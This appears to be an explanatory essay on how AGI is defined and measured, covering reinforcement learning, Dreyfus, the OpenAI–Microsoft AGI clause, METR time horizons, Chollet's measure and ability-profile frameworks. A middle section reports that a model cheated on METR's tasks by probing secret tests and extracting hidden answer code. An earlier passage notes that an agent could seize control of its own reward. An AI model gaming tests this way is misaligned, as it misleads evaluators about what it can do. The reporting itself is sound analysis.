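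A second objective, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, came into wide use around 2025. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Here, the model writes several solutions to a problem and an ordinary program marks them, by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the model's code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the method in unusual detail. Its procedure compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If two attempts out of eight are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

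This is again the well-defined problem of 1955. Developers still write the test that Newell and Simon asked for, which checks proposed solutions, but they no longer write the generator that produces those solutions.

### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted from early on that formal methods would get this far. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had recruited him to evaluate Newell and Simon's programme. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus argued that trying to analyse intelligent behaviour in the language of digital computers systematically excludes three things that people do. First, they use "fringe consciousness", a dim awareness of things that might matter, such as a chess player's sense that one side of the board needs attention. Second, they tell what is essential in a situation from what is accidental, where a program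 has to proceed by trial and error. Third, they tolerate ambiguity, and can act on an unclear remark without first listing everything it could mean.

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four types and accepted that people could program two of them, because those two did not depend on these abilities. He thought progress on the other two would have to wait for a completely different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain, so he was unimpressed by Newell and Simon's steady progress from easy tasks to harder ones. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he rejected the principle that getting from the simple to the complex just takes more of the same. *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* reports that, for practical research, he recommended a partnership in which computers did what they do best, processing discrete symbols in formal structures.

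Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Papert's logic was sound, because the failure of the rules people had tried couldn't show that every procedure would fail. But his argument was no evidence that anyone would find one that worked.

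The methods that eventually worked relied mostly on learning. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, learned by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It examined tens of thousands of positions a second, compared with tens of millions for Stockfish, because its neural network picked out the moves worth examining. This is close to what Dreyfus said a program could not do. Language models also handle a good deal of ambiguity. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Models routinely interpret such sentences correctly without being given explicit rules for them.

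These successes show that Dreyfus was right that researchers would not produce such abilities by writing out the rules of skilled behaviour, but wrong that the abilities had to wait for a new kind of computer. Neural networks run on digital machines, and every step of their arithmetic is formal. Machines now simulate many features of intelligence that nobody has described with the precision assumed in the Dartmouth conjecture, because a precise description of the training procedure was enough.

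Dreyfus made another argument, which results on chess and pronouns don't settle. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart accepted that AI is possible but argued that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a roughly human body and an upbringing in a society roughly like ours. Language models have neither, though they learn from text by people who had both. The argument concerns human-like intelligence, so it is weaker against a forecast only that machines will do certain work.

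### Whether checkable answers produce uneven abilities

The objection remains valid only as a point about tests. A program can mark an algebra problem, but it can't easily assess whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a research question is worth a year's work. If developers train systems most on tasks that can be marked automatically, the systems will probably improve most on those tasks and lag on tasks where good performance is hard to define.

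DeepSeek's results fit this expectation. The company took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it further using only reinforcement learning, producing an experimental model called R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to 71.0 per cent. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, and a final answer can be correct despite both problems. The finished model, R1, had further training to correct them. DeepSeek still reported that R1 was worse than the company's earlier general model at extended conversation and complex role-play, and that it had improved little at software engineering, where slow tests had limited the use of reinforcement learning. Answers in software engineering are largely checkable, so the time a check takes matters as well as whether one exists.

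This comparison can't isolate the cause, because R1 went through several stages of training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They first looked at more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. This suggests that the uneven results came less from the checkable answers than from how developers used them.

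Researchers also disagree about whether such training creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the original models could already find the solutions and that training taught them to do so in fewer attempts. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reports that longer training produced solutions to some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Both findings could be right, because the two studies trained models for different lengths of time. If the result from Yue and colleagues is typical, a model's weaknesses depend heavily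 on what it learned from text, and choosing different problems to grade during training would change them only partly.

Abilities that are hard to mark automatically in training are also hard to mark in a study. Showing that a model's tact has lagged behind its algebra, for example, requires scoring tact. All this evidence therefore mostly compares one checkable ability with another. Developers can also extend training beyond checkable answers by using people's preferences, or a second model's judgement, as the reward, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1's training. This reward is an exact number, but it measures what the judge approves of, which may not be what the developers wanted.

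### Specifying the objective and finding the abilities afterwards

A programmer who wrote a chess program in 1975 knew what task it was for, but developers of language models specify an objective and then run tests to find out what the model can do. An early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80.2 per cent of the time after seeing some worked examples in its prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so the model had probably not memorised most of the answers. OpenAI had not set out to build a system for arithmetic. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to recheck its own steps and try other approaches, which DeepSeek had encouraged only indirectly, by rewarding correct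 answers.

Developers can forecast a model's score on its training objective better than its abilities. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI says it accurately predicted GPT-4's final penalty on text prediction from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's success on some programming problems, but said other abilities remained hard to predict. A forecast of the penalty is precise and easy to check, but it is little help in judging whether the next model will be able to run a laboratory or deceive its users.

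A system may also meet an exact objective in a way that nobody wanted. Legg and Hutter observe that a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, and they compare this to a person taking drugs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* gives the same reason for not relying on AIXI, which would eventually seize control of its reward instead of doing the tasks its makers set.

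Engineers have good reason to formalise part of a problem and build on it, because doing so has produced abilities that earlier researchers tried and failed to specify. This approach helps forecasters much less, because developers have formalised the training objective, while "human-level AI by 2035" is a claim about abilities. Some critics say that the concept of intelligence gets reduced to whatever someone managed to formalise. Even developers who disagree have to choose what to test a finished model for.

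## The view that intelligence is performance on tasks or jobs

Many developers test finished models on work that people do for pay, and some forecasters define intelligence or AGI as success at such work. These definitions are attractive partly because the work is easy to check. An accountancy firm already knows what a good set of accounts looks like, so it can judge a model's accounts without a theory of the mind. The definitions also don't depend on how a model does the work, so people who disagree about whether language models reason can still agree on whether a model's accounts are correct.

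These definitions also help people make decisions. An employer wants to know which work a system could take over, and a finance ministry wants to know how much income tax depends on that work. Neither can learn this from a memory score. Burnell and colleagues, whose own framework measures mental faculties, say that anyone deploying a system still has to test it on the actual workflow, and that such tests can help predict economic effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It advises governments to tie their plans to observable events, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own.

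### Nilsson's test and OpenAI's charter

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, machines must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson recognised that engineers could raise this fraction by building a special-purpose machine for each job. He advised researchers to build general systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs, but his measure doesn't reward generality. A thousand machines that each do one job would score the same as a single machine that could learn all thousand.

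OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to direct each step. "Most" is harder to interpret. Suppose an economy consists of 60 cleaners who earn £20,000 each and 40 programmers who earn £60,000 each. A system that outperforms every programmer but can't clean covers 40 per cent of the jobs and two-thirds of the wages. It meets the definition if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs.

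The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Adding up columns of figures used to be a paid occupation, but few people would pay for it now. If forecasters count only the work that is valuable on the day they check, every job that machines make cheap drops off the list, and the definition becomes harder to meet. They can avoid this by using the jobs and wages of one particular year.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

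OpenAI and Microsoft had to deal with this vagueness because their commercial agreement depended on AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed. For years, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison thinks such an agreement needed a more concrete definition than the charter's.

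In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is much easier to check than the charter's definition, but profit depends on prices, competitors and market size as well as ability. A mediocre system that sold advertising very well could pass the test, and a system that could do every job might fail it if its developers gave it away.

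In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Several of Microsoft's rights still depended on the result. Its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure, lasted until AGI. It kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products no longer ended at AGI but ran through 2032. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed.

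Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the agreement again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) says Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

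On this reading, the contract now uses calendar dates where it used to rely on AGI. OpenAI says the new terms are simpler and more predictable. The companies don't need a panel to determine whether a date, such as the end of 2030, has passed. While the old clause was in force, the philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI was the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chose to end its obligations to Microsoft.

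### Separating breadth from performance

A definition like the charter's sorts systems into those that are AGI and those that aren't. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead uses two scales. The performance scale mostly compares a system with skilled adults, and the generality scale separates systems for a particular task from systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

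| Level | Performance required | Narrow example given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | The protein-structure model AlphaFold |

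A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most of the tasks. In 2023, Morris and her colleagues placed ChatGPT at the "Emerging" level of general AI and thought that no general system had yet reached "Competent". Legg and Hutter's formula gives Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess. Morris's scales show both its strength and its limits by rating it "Virtuoso" for performance and "Narrow" for generality.

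The framework measures what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. This keeps forecasts of ability separate from forecasts about laws, costs and customers. Someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how many count as "most", but "competent on most non-physical tasks by 2035" is a much clearer forecast than "human-level by 2035".

Prominent claims about AGI often lack even this much detail. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Both were talking about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, although OpenAI's charter has defined AGI since 2018.

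### How METR calculates a time horizon

The time horizon puts tasks on a single scale, based on how long skilled people take to do them. METR uses tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts each one several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.

Models generally fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. The curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

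ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *p* is the model's chance of success, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates *β* and *h* from the results. Suppose that *h* is 8 hours and *β* is about 0.69, so that the odds halve each time the length doubles:

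| Time a skilled person needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 50 per cent time horizon is 8 hours and its 80 per cent time horizon is 2 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both figures for each model. The hours measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner. An 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for a day, because it fails half of the 8-hour tasks, and the ones it passes are software tasks with clear instructions.

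The top of the curve depends on fairly few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty in the estimates for the best models. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that models had nearly saturated the larger collection too.

### A result that depends on the treatment of cheating

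The estimate can also depend on what counts as a success. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests used to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

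METR calculated the 50 per cent time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the last figure at nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval for the second estimate runs to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

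OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions in response.

The three estimates complicate the claim that task-based definitions are neutral about mechanism. METR cares whether a model solved the problem or found the answer key, even though it doesn't care whether the model thinks like a programmer. An employer would also care, since a clerk who copies last year's figures into this year's accounts hasn't done the accounts. A task-based definition can stay neutral about what happens inside the machine as long as it specifies which methods are allowed. According to METR, the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats, so two testers applying the same rule could still get different results.

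METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but a week would fit the direction of METR's earlier measurements.

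### Why success on tasks may not add up to a job

A job usually strings tasks together, and small failure rates accumulate. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which must succeed for the next to be of any use, and a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The system would almost always succeed when tested one step at a time, but two in five of a client's projects would still go wrong. To finish nine projects in ten, it would need to be about 99 per cent reliable at each step.

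The independence assumption matters. If all the failures fall on the same few difficult projects, 95 per cent of projects succeed, but if no project has more than one failure, only half do. Recovery matters even more. If the system notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time and the project about 97.5 per cent. A test of single steps doesn't measure how failures cluster or whether the system notices them.

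Another gap comes from the tasks a system can't do at all. If a system can do 18 of a job's 20 tasks but can't calm an angry customer or take responsibility for a refund, the employer still needs a person. If every job had 20 tasks and a system could do a random 90 per cent of all tasks, it could do every task in only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, of jobs. The tasks that real systems can't do aren't random. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would leave more jobs fully covered. But doing 90 per cent of tasks is still a different target from doing 90 per cent of jobs, and AI researchers' forecasts in surveys differ by decades depending on whether they are asked about tasks (HLMI) or occupations (FAOL).

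Counting whole jobs can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose ten people each have the 20-task job, all the tasks take equal time, and the system takes over 18 of them. One person could do the remaining two tasks for all ten positions, so the employer could cut nine positions even though the system can't do a single whole job. This system scores zero on Nilsson's fraction but 90 per cent on a count of tasks weighted by wages. The second figure is closer to what would happen to the staff if the employer can separate the tasks. That may not be possible if, for example, a doctor can make the final decision only because she examined the patient herself.

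OpenAI's published figures show such unevenness within one kind of job. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

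AI agents succeed far less often on OpenAI's own work than METR's tests would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's benchmark greatly overestimate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice, and that the gap is widening. He blames the need for automatic marking, which favours clearly defined tasks over the messier ones found in real work. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't like for like. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, its figures understate the improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

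### Adding what the tasks leave out

Defenders of task-based definitions can accept all of this arithmetic and revise their definitions to account for it, without needing a theory of intelligence. If a job consists of ten dependent steps, the definition can require all ten in sequence. If customers expect reliability, it can require success 80 or 99 per cent of the time instead of half. If two tasks out of 20 keep a person in the job, it can make those two compulsory.

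Developers and testers have started to make such changes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes several tests of longer assignments. OpenAI's GDPval v2 draws on projects in consulting, finance and design. In a legal benchmark, models must find facts across several documents and meet every requirement of a detailed brief. On its main measure, a submission with a material error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions on a financial analysis test correctly in all five attempts.

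The last figure shows what a reliability requirement adds. If the model had the same chance of answering every question correctly and its attempts were independent, that chance would be about 91 per cent, because 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.625. If it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, it would score 62.5 per cent on a single attempt. An ordinary average doesn't show whether a system occasionally makes mistakes on any task or consistently fails at certain ones. A manager deciding what to delegate would find the second kind of system much easier to work with.

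A list of tasks can also have a threshold set in advance. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about current AI, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten quite different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. This defines "most" before anyone knows the results. METR's collection of tasks has changed over time, so anyone forecasting that a model will reach a one-week horizon has to specify which version they mean. Otherwise, a change in the tasks could determine whether the forecast comes true, even if the models stay the same.

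These additions make the tests more expensive and harder to check. Having three people spend four weeks each on a task takes 480 hours of skilled work and yields one point on the curve. METR's November update includes tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original collection. Estimating a time takes less work than timing people, but it makes the scale less certain at the long end, where the best models score.

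Open-ended work also needs human judges. In the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR did see improvement, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These judgments are probably closer to an employer's than automatic scores are, but they depend on what METR's researchers find useful, and another laboratory's staff might use a different standard.

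The most direct way to close the gap is to give the system an employer's actual work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, gave six models tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the institute's standard for an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's index of capabilities, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch's trial comes close to Nilsson's employment test for a single workplace. To run the full test, a forecaster would have to repeat the trial across thousands of occupations, with each employer's standard written down beforehand.

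## The view that intelligence is the ability to learn, or a set of mental abilities

Employers usually expect a new employee to learn things beyond the tasks in the job description, such as how to use new software. Nilsson's employment test does not measure this ability to learn. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and at Google DeepMind instead divide intelligence into mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and test each one.

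### How developers can buy skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes how Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves. In 1973, Allen Newell had listed what people use when they play chess, including planning and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to win. Researchers learned little about human thought from Deep Blue's success.

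Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more practice data. His extreme example is a program that stores situations from a video game along with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything really new.

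OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, shows that heavy practice can produce strong but limited skill. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

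### Chollet's definition

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. "Skill" is the level of performance that counts as solving the task, and "value" is how much the person doing the measuring cares about it. The full formula also takes into account how likely the system is to reach that level, so a system that learns a game only half the time gets half the credit.

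The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well is 1,000 bits long.

Priors are the share of this program that the system effectively has before it starts practising. If it would take another 800 bits to specify the program to someone who already had the system, its priors are 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so reading a lot of Roman history would barely change a language model's priors, but reading a strategy guide to the game would raise them.

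Experience is the relevant information in the practice that the system doesn't yet have, again as a share of the 1,000 bits. Each repetition of a lesson adds to experience only if the system hasn't yet absorbed it, which penalises slow learners.

Generalisation difficulty measures how far the simplest solution to the practice problems falls short in the test. In Chollet's example, a learner must label points on a line after seeing two of them, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A learner that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. If the simplest rule from practice always worked in the test, the difficulty would be zero, and the task would add nothing to a system's measured intelligence, however well the system performed.

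Now suppose that three systems reach the same score in the game, with skill and value both set at 1:

| System | Plays | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 20 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 2 million | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| System with most of the strategy built in | 20 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three systems have the same game score, but they get different results on Chollet's measure. The slow learner played 100,000 times as often as the fast learner, yet its result is still a fifth of the fast learner's, because most of those plays gave it no new information. The last system also needed only 20 plays, but its result is the lowest because its developers had already built in most of what it needed. A tester therefore can't infer intelligence from a small number of plays without also knowing what the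 system started with.

### Using the definition, and what it leaves out

Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real system, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Chollet also concedes that fully measuring a system's priors would usually be impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar priors, choosing a skill level they can all reach, and seeing which one reaches it with the least experience.

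To compare machines with people, Chollet wants tasks that rely only on knowledge humans are born with. He draws on a theory from developmental psychology that people innately expect objects to persist and agents to pursue goals, and have a basic sense of number and geometry. He also wants the tasks to be new to both the system and its developers. He designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to meet these conditions.

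A forecaster could follow the same advice without using the formula. For example, they could forecast that by 2035 a system will learn 50 unpublished games to the level of a good human player, with no more practice than people need. This is quite different from forecasting that a system will play 50 well-known games well.

One objection is that a system can be very capable without learning anything. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, imagines a language model with frozen weights, which consistently answers problems of a certain kind correctly but can't learn from new information. Ng counts the model as intelligent in that domain and treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension. Chollet would call the frozen model a product of intelligence and would look for the intelligence in the process that produced it. A hospital that needs X-rays read has little reason to care about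 this distinction if a frozen model reads them well.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with almost the same title as Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet could accept this, since he says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for research.

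For forecasting, the main limitation is that practice is sometimes easy to get. A computer can play 2 million games in simulation, but nobody would let a system practise on 2 million surgical patients. If developers can simulate a job, a very inefficient learner could therefore take it over long before it could learn surgery. Chollet acknowledges that efficiency also involves computing power, time, energy and risk, but he leaves them out of his formula. A forecast about jobs would have to include some of them.

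### Ten domains and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities such as induction below those.

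Hendrycks and his colleagues take ten domains from the theory and give each a maximum of 10 percentage points:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
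| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
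| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It earned half marks for induction and zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. It also scored zero on long-term memory storage, which one might test by introducing the system to someone and asking it for that person's name the next day. Adaptation and memory storage are both close to what Chollet means by learning.

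The paper specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can score a new system using the best tests available. This makes the definition harder to train for, but two people could give the same system different totals. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table therefore covers only systems that newer ones have overtaken, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage isn't evidence about a model released in 2026.

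### What the total hides

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth scores 90 per cent, as does a system with 9 points out of 10 in every domain. If the first system lacks long-term memory storage, it might draft an excellent contract on Monday and remember nothing about the client on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this form of "amnesia" would severely limit a system despite its high total, and they recommend reporting the score for each domain alongside the total.

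Elsewhere, they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. This doesn't fit well with adding up the scores, since a car with nine perfect parts and no fuel pump would score 90 per cent but wouldn't run. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which quotes GPT-5's total as 58 per cent, also objects that an arithmetic mean can hide severe weaknesses in essential abilities.

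One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. The system with no long-term memory storage would then score 0 instead of the 90 per cent an average gives it, while the system with 9 out of 10 everywhere would still score 90. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0 too, and the total would not show the large improvements in mathematics and reasoning.

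The weights raise a similar problem. Hendrycks and his colleagues weighted the domains equally to emphasise breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Chollet would probably object to some of the domains. He argues that tests of flexibility should leave out abilities like reading and writing, which people acquire through experience, because a system that learned efficiently could acquire them too. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points and 18 of GPT-4's 27. Without those three domains, GPT-5 would score 40 per cent (28 of 70 points) and GPT-4 would score 13 per cent (9 of 70).

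However, the weights don't affect what counts as AGI. Hendrycks and his colleagues set AGI at 100 per cent, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain, whatever the weights. Their threshold therefore avoids the problem in the earlier example, where changing the weights for software and learning changed whether a system had reached human level. The weights do matter when someone uses the total to judge how close AGI is.

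This makes it risky to extrapolate the total. It rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, and at that rate it would gain the remaining 43 points and reach 100 per cent in early 2029. But memory storage scored zero both times, which gives no evidence about when it will improve. If it stayed at zero, the total could never exceed 90 per cent.

### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, has no overall score. It has ten faculties, but they are not the same ten as in *A Definition of AGI*. Eight are basic:

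- perception
- generation (producing text, speech and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics is not a separate faculty. The DeepMind group recommends measuring speed across all the faculties because speed depends partly on hardware.

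A tester would give a system a wide range of tasks aimed at particular faculties. The tasks should preferably be held out, meaning that their developers keep them private so the system can't have seen the answers in training. An independent organisation should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. A sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, and the tester would report the percentage of the sample that the system beat on each faculty.

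With this profile, nobody can hide a failure of memory behind a high score for reasoning. The framework also connects each score to actual people, whereas full marks in *A Definition of AGI* represent a well-educated person who has mastered everything on the test. But "human level" still needs care. A system above the median on all ten faculties beats at least half the sample on each one, yet far fewer than half of the people in the sample may be above the median on all ten themselves. If the faculties were unrelated, the proportion would be

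0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about one person in a thousand. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true proportion would be higher, but a typical person would still fail. A forecast that AI will exceed the human median on every faculty therefore sets a higher standard than a forecast that it will match a typical human.

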